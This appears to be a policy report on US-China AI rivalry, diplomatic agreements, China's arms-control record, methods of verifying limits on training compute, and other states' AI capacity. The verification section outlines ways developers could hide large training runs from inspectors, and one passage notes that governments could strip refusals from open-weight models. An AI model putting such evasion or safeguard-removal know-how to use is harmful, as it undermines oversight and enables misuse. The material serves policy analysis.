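Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can bring a model close to the original but gives it nothing to imitate beyond that point. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost gave a second reason, paraphrasing him as saying that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and make it "difficult to truly surpass".

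A Chinese company can imitate a US model by training on code the model writes, then use its own reinforcement learning to improve on that code, because software tests show whether new code works. But reinforcement learning requires computing power that Chinese companies lack. A company that stole a finished US model would catch up for a while, then face the same shortage when building the next one.

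China could also take the lead by finding a much better training method. Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find such methods faster than those with many, since new ideas need experiments, which need chips. Researchers aren't moving to China in large numbers either. Research cited by Qian found that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

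Early in 2026, Chinese developers were pessimistic about outclassing American models before 2030. After the release of GLM-5.2 in June, Elon Musk predicted that by early 2027 China would match the best models American companies had released at the time of his prediction. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

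## Whether China would make and keep an agreement

By late November 2026, China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to let only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither had agreed to limit the models it builds. China has usually refused arms limits that would keep it weaker than its rivals, and it has kept its promises best when other countries could check them.

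### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, but American officials disagree about who wanted the talks. McGuire writes that Beijing had long sought a dialogue as a way to gain access to American technology. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council, says the Americans pushed for it and Beijing gave them "the cold shoulder". In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he recalls that Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and agreed to talk once they saw little downside.

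According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in May 2024 to explain the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This matches the accounts of four participants, who told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation considered runaway AI an academic concern. China's public summary called the talks constructive but also recorded a protest against American restrictions on its AI industry. Both governments therefore agree that export controls came up. The Americans considered the subject a diversion, but Beijing saw the controls as the main thing the United States was doing about Chinese AI.

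Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the White House published the wording and an official Chinese summary echoed it. This is the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have publicly confirmed.

The limit is narrow, because AI may still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets as long as a person decides whether to fire. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither country has offered the other a way to check its compliance. McGuire doubts that the agreement can serve as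 a model, because he thinks there is no other military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

The talks then lapsed, mainly because the US government lost interest. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them, and Gewirtz recalls senior officials in the new administration mocking the idea of AI safety.

### Three summits in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in Washington in spring 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

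The AI talks began after about 18 weeks. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, and China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). McGuire had wanted AI talks to cover safety alone, but the same officials now handled both AI risks and trade disputes, which makes it easier for either side to demand a concession on one in return for a concession on the other.

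When Xi visited Washington a few days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI". The White House had presented its own preference as a joint decision, which is a reason for caution about other agreements described only by American officials.

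Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its new rule on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

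Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal with Xi. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role, so the two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. Xi's call for human control does not commit China to anything, though it sounds more responsible than Trump's warning about regulation.

Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The published Chinese accounts mention only human control in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work. As Bessent describes it, the understanding would rule out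 very little, since an officer could order an attack and let AI choose every target.

| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What only American officials described |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | A focus on keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | Further talks in November; a channel for AI incidents | A shared decision to say "super intelligence" |
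| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Cooperation on AI in general terms | Humans involved in major military operations; "joint guardrails" |

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders, not a session of specialists. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, but neither government has reported that they did.

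### Would anyone answer the hotline?

The incident channel could be useful even if China never accepts a limit on its models. But as of 17 November neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after a warning.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. China already requires this for cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. The United States has only state laws, so Washington might have nothing to pass on until a company chose to tell it.

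The two countries would then need a common threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo suggests reporting any AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it might have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, which was an important warning even though it did limited damage.

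China has also cut off contact during disputes with the United States. It cancelled talks on military safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The maritime talks later resumed, and the two countries held their annual session in Shanghai in 2026, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Beijing has treated contact as a favour it can withdraw, whereas Washington wants it most during a crisis. If Beijing treated an AI hotline the same way, the hotline could fail when an accident looked like an attack.

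Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he has low expectations of any grand bargain and would put the effort into technical talks about testing. He thinks Chinese developers test much less for extreme risks than American ones, so even general advice could make Chinese models safer. But a developer who learns how to test for a dangerous ability may also learn something about how to build it.

### China's record on arms control

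McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms-control commitments poor but gives no examples. The main cases are mixed:

| Subject | What China promised or refused | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Stopped testing in July 1996 and signed the test-ban treaty that September | No confirmed test since; American officials allege a small secret one in 2020, which China denies |
| Chemical weapons | Joined the global ban in 1997 | Has accepted hundreds of inspections; Washington questions whether it declared everything |
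| Nuclear aid to Iran | Promised in 1997 to start no new projects | Largely kept |
| Missile exports | Promised restraint in 1992, 1994 and 2000 | Sales of complete missiles mostly stopped; Chinese companies went on supplying parts and technology |
| Commercial hacking | Promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for its companies | Hacking fell, then rose again |
| Strategic nuclear weapons | Refuses to negotiate reductions with the United States and Russia | Its arsenal has grown quickly |

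China's record of compliance is strongest on nuclear testing. The allegation that it conducted a test in 2020 remains unproven, and the monitoring organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty said its data could not confirm it. China has never ratified the treaty, but neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

Missile exports are the clearest case of broken promises. In the early 1990s China supplied Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. The United States imposed sanctions, lifted them when China promised to follow international export guidelines, and imposed them again in 1993 after finding that transfers had continued. China then made a more precise promise not to export missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It mostly kept that promise for complete missiles, which are hard to hide, but the trade in components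 continued.

The 2015 hacking pledge is probably the closest parallel to an AI agreement, because it concerned a valuable commercial activity that is hard to trace. Xi made it while the Obama administration was threatening sanctions. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, though the decline began in 2014, the year before the pledge. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge and had charged two Chinese hackers. The two countries were then in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking it. China denied the accusations and complained about American spying, but the pledge allowed spying that did not serve companies.

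China has not agreed to limit its strategic weapons, so it has no record of keeping or breaking such an agreement. It argues that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. In 2023 it had about 500 operational warheads by the Pentagon's estimate, while the other two had roughly 1,700 each. China began official nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023 and suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

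### Limits as a trap

McGuire writes that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beijing made a similar argument in 1963, when it denounced the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. China tested its first bomb the next year. It signed the 1996 ban on all tests only after completing a final series of its own.

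This history suggests that China accepts a limit once it has what it thinks it needs. That counts against McGuire's plan to widen the American lead first, because a larger gap would give Beijing more reason to see a limit as a trap. But the missile and hacking promises are some evidence for his plan, because China made both under the threat of sanctions or in return for relief from them.

Whether an AI limit would favour the leader depends on its form. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American advantage of about 16 to 1 in computing power. A cap on training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would instead help China narrow the gap. No released Chinese model had reached that level by October 2026, so China could keep growing towards it while the largest American developers had to stop. American officials might call that a trap too. The Los Angeles Times describes a similar complaint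 that Beijing won concessions in earlier negotiations on trade and cybersecurity by claiming to be behind.

Cai Cuihong also warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. An agreement that listed the forbidden activities precisely would partly address her concern.

### America's record

The United States has more often left agreements openly than broken them in secret. It withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights in 2020. It had for years accused Russia of cheating on the intermediate-range treaty, with good evidence. But international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal, to which China was also a party.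 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

Leaving an agreement with notice is more honest than cheating in secret and gives the other side time to react, but it is still a serious problem for a partner that has given up something it cannot easily recover. If China halted its largest training runs for two years and a new US president then withdrew, Chinese developers could not get that time back. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel is a treaty, so a president can abandon them without asking Congress, much as Trump dropped the Biden administration's talks.

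The United States has also resisted inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons, partly because inspectors might learn American biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to protect.

### How much the record predicts

China's record is a good guide to which limits it would refuse. Chinese companies are seven or eight months behind, close enough to hope to catch up, so Beijing would probably reject any limit that made the gap permanent. The missile and hacking cases also suggest that China would keep a vague promise about AI less faithfully once companies could profit from ignoring it and outsiders could not easily detect violations.

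China's record on missile exports is a poorer guide to whether it would keep rules against loss of control of AI. A country that secretly exports missiles gains money or influence and mostly endangers others, but one that secretly trains an AI system it cannot control also endangers itself. This gives Beijing a reason to keep such a rule even when nobody is watching, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real and think their own engineers could not manage it. Beijing also has firmer control over its AI companies than it had over arms exporters in the 1990s, so it would have more trouble blaming a breach on a company acting alone.

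Past American conduct raises the same doubt in Beijing. Because each government can point to reasons not to rely on the other's word, verification matters more than reputation.

### How to check a limit on training

McGuire says any AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". That overstates the difficulty of verifying a limit on very large training runs, though some other limits would be nearly impossible to verify.

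Large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts three months needs about 32,000 of these chips. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as the homes in a small city. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, needs only about 320 chips over the same period and could fit in one large room. Newer chips reduce the number needed for both runs.

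The simplest check is to count chips. Each government would declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would compare serial numbers at randomly chosen sites with sales records. Few factories can make such chips, so inspectors could also monitor new production there. The weak point is the first declaration, because nobody outside China knows exactly how many chips its companies have smuggled in or how many usable ones its factories have made. Even a small error in the count could matter. The smuggling network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips would have handled about 5,000 at roughly $30,000 each. In three months, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the largest known Chinese training run.

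Inspectors could also visit data centres, using satellites and electricity records to find large sites. They could examine the cables between chips, since training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, while answering users' questions needs much smaller groups. A treaty could require operators to keep chips in small groups with slow links between them, and inspectors could seal the equipment and leave cameras. But reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, consists largely of a model generating answers, so its data traffic can look much like that of an ordinary commercial service. It also needs less communication between distant chips. Developers might also divide a training run among several sites that each looked harmless.

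A third check uses records of the training. During a run, the developer would regularly save a copy of the model and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing about the model but changes if anyone alters the file. Later, inspectors would pick some stretches of the run at random, repeat them with the declared data and code, and check whether the results matched the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified 10 stretches out of 1,000, checking 100 would have about a 65% chance of exposing at least one. This works only for runs that the developer declares, so inspectors would also need to use the chip count to show that no large amount of computing was missing from the records. Exact repetition is also difficult, because large groups of chips don't always produce identical results.

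Much of the equipment needed to verify an agreement is undeveloped or unproven. Seals and meters would have to withstand tampering by a government's engineers, who could work on them undisturbed for months. The two countries would need a computer they both trusted to repeat parts of a training run, so that inspectors could check a company's work without taking its secrets home. No two governments are publicly known to have tried such a system on a working frontier data centre.

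Any fixed limit on training compute would also become less effective as algorithms improved, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller training runs. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know how a company uses its models internally, and counting chips may reveal almost nothing about an important new idea.

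Verification only has to catch large breaches early enough for the other side to respond, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could add to what inspectors find. Most inspections would take place in the United States, since American developers have far more computing power. The US government would have to let Chinese inspectors into the country's most valuable companies, and there is little sign that it is ready to. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers even for formal talks on governing AI.

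### Acts that would show good or bad faith

The most convincing early sign of Chinese good faith would be for China to promptly report an embarrassing accident through the incident channel before Washington discovered it. Sending engineers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT to the next round, with test results to discuss, would also be a clear change from Geneva. Continuing the talks after the next dispute over chips or Taiwan would be another good sign. Beijing did this in a small way when it went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after the new chip rule, although Xi also wanted the meeting for trade reasons.

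China would give much stronger evidence by declaring its large data centres and letting outsiders check a few, because doing so would expose military and commercial information. Stopping a Chinese company's training run to keep a promise would be stronger evidence still.

If Beijing suspended the incident channel over an unrelated dispute, that would suggest it still values the channel mainly as leverage. Concealing an AI accident that later spread abroad would be a worse sign. The discovery of an undeclared cluster of tens of thousands of chips after China had signed a limit would be close to proof of bad faith. A refusal to open military sites would be much weaker evidence, since the United States would almost certainly refuse too.

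The United States could show good faith by passing a federal law that required companies to report incidents, which would give it incident reports to send through the channel. It could also put any limit into a treaty or statute that would outlast one president. If it tightened chip controls immediately after China accepted a limit, or used inspections to identify targets for sabotage, China would have good reason to think the agreement was a trap.

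## Russia, the Gulf states and other governments

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other governments, several of which want advanced AI of their own. In 2026, most of these governments could not build a frontier model even if they had American or Chinese chips, and the rest needed those chips to build one.

### Russia

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would be "ruler of the world", a line Regnum's *Наш ценностный код* (2026) quotes. On 26 November 2026, at the annual AI conference of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, he said that the situation had changed "radically" and that even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He proposed a new national strategy, running to 2036, to spread AI through the whole economy, partly because Russia is short of workers. The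 proposed strategy resembles China's AI Plus plan more than a race for superintelligence.

Putin still wants Russia to have its own large general-purpose models. In November 2025 he called them vital to sovereignty and asked for a national task force (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). He fears that a foreign supplier could "press a button" and switch Russia's AI off, and that Russians would absorb foreign values from models trained abroad. Either fear is a reason to build a model good enough for Russians to use, but not a reason to build one that leads the world.

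He also worries about the cost. He said the most advanced models need "huge new investments" and that their commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed" (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)). His change of mind may not be wholly sincere, because the leader of a country that has fallen behind has an obvious motive to say that leading matters less than it used to.

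Sberbank, which calls its technology business Sber, develops Russia's best-known models under the name GigaChat. It released three in the second half of 2026:

| Release | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | "Came close" to DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures, according to Sber (2026) |
| September | GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning | "Russian answer" to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from early 2025, according to Dexter (2026), in *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* |
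| November | GigaChat 4 | In the leading group with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and others in Sber's own tests, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* |

In October Dmitry Solntsev, who runs Sberbank's Siberian division, said that GigaChat was only about a month behind the latest DeepSeek model, compared with a year when the project began (Vek's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026)). Even if GigaChat 4 matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is much further behind the American models. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind them, so it performed like American models from about September 2025. A Russian model that reached that level in late November 2026 would be about 14 months behind. The July comparison implies a similar gap, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as an OpenAI model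 from April 2025.

Both estimates rely on Sber's claims about its own products. Sber also left the best American models out of its November comparison, so the true gap is probably larger.

Sanctions are a large part of the reason. The United States and its allies have banned sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Russian factories cannot make anything comparable. The most powerful Russian supercomputer on public rankings before the invasion, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips. These are roughly equivalent to 500 H100s, below the 750 that count as significant under Washington's new rule on overseas data centres. Regnum writes that Russian developers train their models on "domestic computing power", which almost certainly means foreign chips installed in Russia.

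Smugglers have eased some of the shortage. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers with advanced AI chips to Russia in five months, or nearly 9,000 chips at eight per server. If they were all H100s and someone connected them at one site, they could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, slightly more than the largest known Chinese training run used. There is no public evidence that anyone in Russia has done this. Sanctions seem to have made chips scarce and expensive in Russia without cutting off the supply.

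Putin's warnings about AI are mostly about misuse. In his November speech he said that AI agents could become a more powerful means of doing harm in war, and mentioned a surge in AI cyberattacks that specialists call "black October". He also wants rules listing the actions that agents may not take without a human, according to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ* (2026). Such rules could help prevent loss of control, but he said in the same speech that Russia must avoid "excessive bans" because nobody can block the technology.

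German Gref, the head of Sberbank, has been less consistent. In June 2026 he said that people sometimes talked too much about AI's risks, and that Europe had dropped out of the race by regulating too early (RB.RU's *ИИ — первая технология, «хакнувшая» мозг* (2026)). By October he was calling the pace of AI one of the biggest challenges and a cause for alarm (Prime's *Греф назвал темпы развития ИИ одним из самых больших "вызовов"* (2026)). On the scale of regard for risk, the Russian leadership is probably aware that AI could escape control but unconcerned about it, though it takes cyberattacks seriously. Russia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and no Russian company made the safety commitments in Seoul.

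Russia has also opposed new limits on military AI. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each country should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. Russia voted against General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023, when 152 countries voted in favor, and in 2024, when 166 did. The United States voted for both but joined Russia in opposing a similar one in 2025. Russia's army wants drones that can find their targets when the enemy jams their radio links, which requires small, reliable models rather than frontier ones.

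### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money and legal access to Nvidia's best chips that Russia lacks. They mostly want to own data centres and sell computing power. Saudi Arabia aims to be the world's third-largest AI hub, after the United States and China (Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). The head of the Emirati company G42 hopes to export AI services (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

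| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42, controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon | Humain, 51% owned by the sovereign wealth fund and 49% by Saudi Aramco |
| Planned capacity | A 5-gigawatt campus, starting with the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | 3 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 by 2034 |
| Partners or tenants | OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft | xAI, Amazon, Nebius |
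| Access to American chips | Licence-free for approved buyers | By licence, which Washington can revoke |

The US Commerce Department set the terms for the UAE in a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The Emirati government, G42, G42's cloud division Core42 and a list of American companies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. Every other buyer in the country still needs one. The change followed Emirati airstrikes on Iran in support of the American war there, and American officials said the strikes showed the UAE was a reliable ally (Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*).

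Under the rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how a company could satisfy it. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. But June Park, a political economist in Singapore, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026).

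This gives Washington considerable leverage. Almost all the chips come from Nvidia, and those from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. Saudi Arabia could turn to Huawei, whose cloud business has operated there since 2023, but Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China. Washington could therefore stop either country's expansion within months, though chips already installed would keep working.

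Washington might hesitate to do so, because the dependence is mutual. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and an Abu Dhabi company paid $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The United States also has military bases in the region. So far Washington has used its leverage to keep chips away from China, reward an ally and seek ownership of G42. The July rule does not make access to chips depend on how dangerous the models the buyer trains are.

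To train a frontier model, either country would need enough chips and a research team close to the frontier, and neither has shown that it has such a team. The chatbot made by Saudi Arabia's Humain serves Arabic speakers, and the company has worked with Nvidia's open models to train it (Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*). In October Humain expanded its Nvidia order to about 27,000 chips (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Each chip is considerably faster than an H100, so together they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three months. But 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American client, and Humain has promised much of the rest to other customers.

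The UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Emirati company G42 has published a frontier safety policy, but METR's comparison of such policies includes none from Saudi Arabia's Humain. Neither government has said what it would give up to reduce catastrophic risk.

Iranian strikes have shown that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable. In March 2026 they damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its zones there. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit another Amazon site, in Bahrain, because it had supplied intelligence to the American military. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten such attacks to stop a rival's superintelligence project. Iran had a different motive, but its strikes make such threats more believable.

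### France, South Korea, India and Japan

Mistral, the leading French developer, is an example of what a company outside the United States and China can achieve with money and talent. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Five months later, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a round that MGX helped to lead.

Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If training took three months, it used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, about half as much as the largest known Chinese run. Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026, and Sber compared GigaChat 4 with that model and several Chinese open-weight models. Sber's choice is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that Mistral is at best level with leading Chinese developers, seven or eight months behind the Americans. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it the same overall grade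 as DeepSeek, an F.

| | What it is building | What it depends on | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral's models; large data centres, one with Emirati money | Nvidia chips | Bound by the EU AI Act; has an evaluation institute |
| South Korea | State-backed models, chosen by competition | Nvidia chips, though Korean companies make most of the world's fast AI memory | Legal safety duties for models above 10²⁶ FLOP since January 2026 |
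| India | Subsidised computing and models for Indian languages | Nvidia chips | Voluntary guidelines; has a safety institute |
| Japan | State-backed models; an advanced chip factory | Nvidia chips until its own factory succeeds | A 2025 AI law without penalties; has a safety institute |

All four signed the Bletchley Declaration, and three of them are American allies that would probably be part of any Western slowdown. All four could also slow others down or help them catch up. AI chips need Korean memory, and chipmakers everywhere need Japanese equipment and materials.

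### North Korea, Iran and Israel

Little is publicly known about North Korea's AI research. Its scientists publish some papers, and its state media have shown Kim Jong Un inspecting drones said to use AI. Sanctions keep it from buying advanced chips openly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies, so the country already benefits from models it could not build. The government has said almost nothing about catastrophic risk from AI, though in 2024 it joined Russia and Belarus in voting against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

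Iran has announced a national AI platform, but it too is under sanctions and has been at war with the United States. Iranian hackers have used American chatbots to do research and write phishing messages. There is no sign that Iran could train a model near the frontier, and little is publicly known about whether its leaders have considered the risk of losing control of one.

Israel has far more talent, and Nvidia designs some of its products there. Safe Superintelligence, the American company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has an office in Tel Aviv. The Israeli army has used AI extensively to choose targets in Gaza. Israel signed the Bletchley Declaration and depends on American chips and goodwill. Outsiders don't know what its military has built in secret, though a large training cluster would be hard to conceal in such a small country.

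### Hosting computers and adapting models

Countries that trail the leaders can still affect whether a slowdown works, for example by hosting other countries' computers. xAI plans a Saudi site of more than 500 megawatts to train and run future versions of Grok. If an American law limited training only inside the United States, a company could move its largest training runs to such a site. To prevent this, the law would have to cover American companies wherever they train, or Washington would have to attach the same limit to its chip exports.

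Inspectors would have to count these chips too. A 5-gigawatt campus could power more than 100 three-month runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. In a crisis, the host government could seize the computers, although it would struggle to maintain or replace them without Nvidia.

The other way is to adapt open-weight models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026 South Korea dropped Naver from its competition for a national model, partly because Naver had used a component with Qwen's trained parameters. Russia now supplies open-weight models too, as Sber has released GigaChat 4 under a licence that lets anyone modify it.

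Adapting a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A government that wants help with hacking could download GLM-5.3 and train away the model's refusals, even if its own developers were years behind. However, an adapted model is rarely much more capable than the original. If the leading countries stopped publishing weights, they would hold back many more governments than an American pause in training would on its own.

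### After one year or five

How quickly any of these states could catch up with a West that slowed down depends on how far behind they are and how much the West slows. In the most favourable case for them, Western developers would stop improving their models completely while everyone else continued at the usual pace. A country *G* months behind would then draw level after *G* months. If the West continued at half speed, it would take 2*G* months.

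On these assumptions, Russia would still be about two months behind after a one-year halt, even if Sber's claims are accurate. Mistral would catch up after seven or eight months if France stayed outside the halt. But these followers keep up partly by learning from the leaders, and they would have to continue with much less computing power and no newer models to copy except China's.

The computing power needed is a better guide. Suppose that today's best model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate. The table shows how many H100s a country would need to match that model in a three-month run:

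| Length of the halt | FLOP needed at the end | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 107,000 |
| Five years | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |

After one year, Russia would need about 12 times as many chips as the Indian company shipped. The Gulf states might have enough chips in their data centres, but most would belong to American customers. Neither country has a team that has trained such a model. Apart from China, no country outside the Western alliances is likely to overtake the West within a year.

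After five years, nearly all of these governments, including Russia and perhaps Iran, could find 1,300 chips. Those chips would only let them match a 2026 model, and they would need more computing power to go further. Even matching it depends on algorithms continuing to improve at the same rate, which is doubtful if the Western researchers behind much of the progress stop work.

During a five-year Western halt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have the best chance of going beyond the 2026 frontier, because they could hire Western researchers who had lost their jobs. They would still need a steady supply of chips, and a US government that had stopped its own developers would have little reason to keep allowing chip exports. Russia would depend on China for chips or models. The halt would therefore be risky mainly if the US failed to control its chip exports, or if China continued and shared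 what it built.

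## What happens when one side slows

If the West slows down, it is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a less careful rival is more likely to build the most powerful systems first. Economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off. They had to invent most of their numbers, so we can't use their models to estimate how large the danger is, but we can use them to identify which facts would determine whether slowing alone is wise.

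### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

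A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

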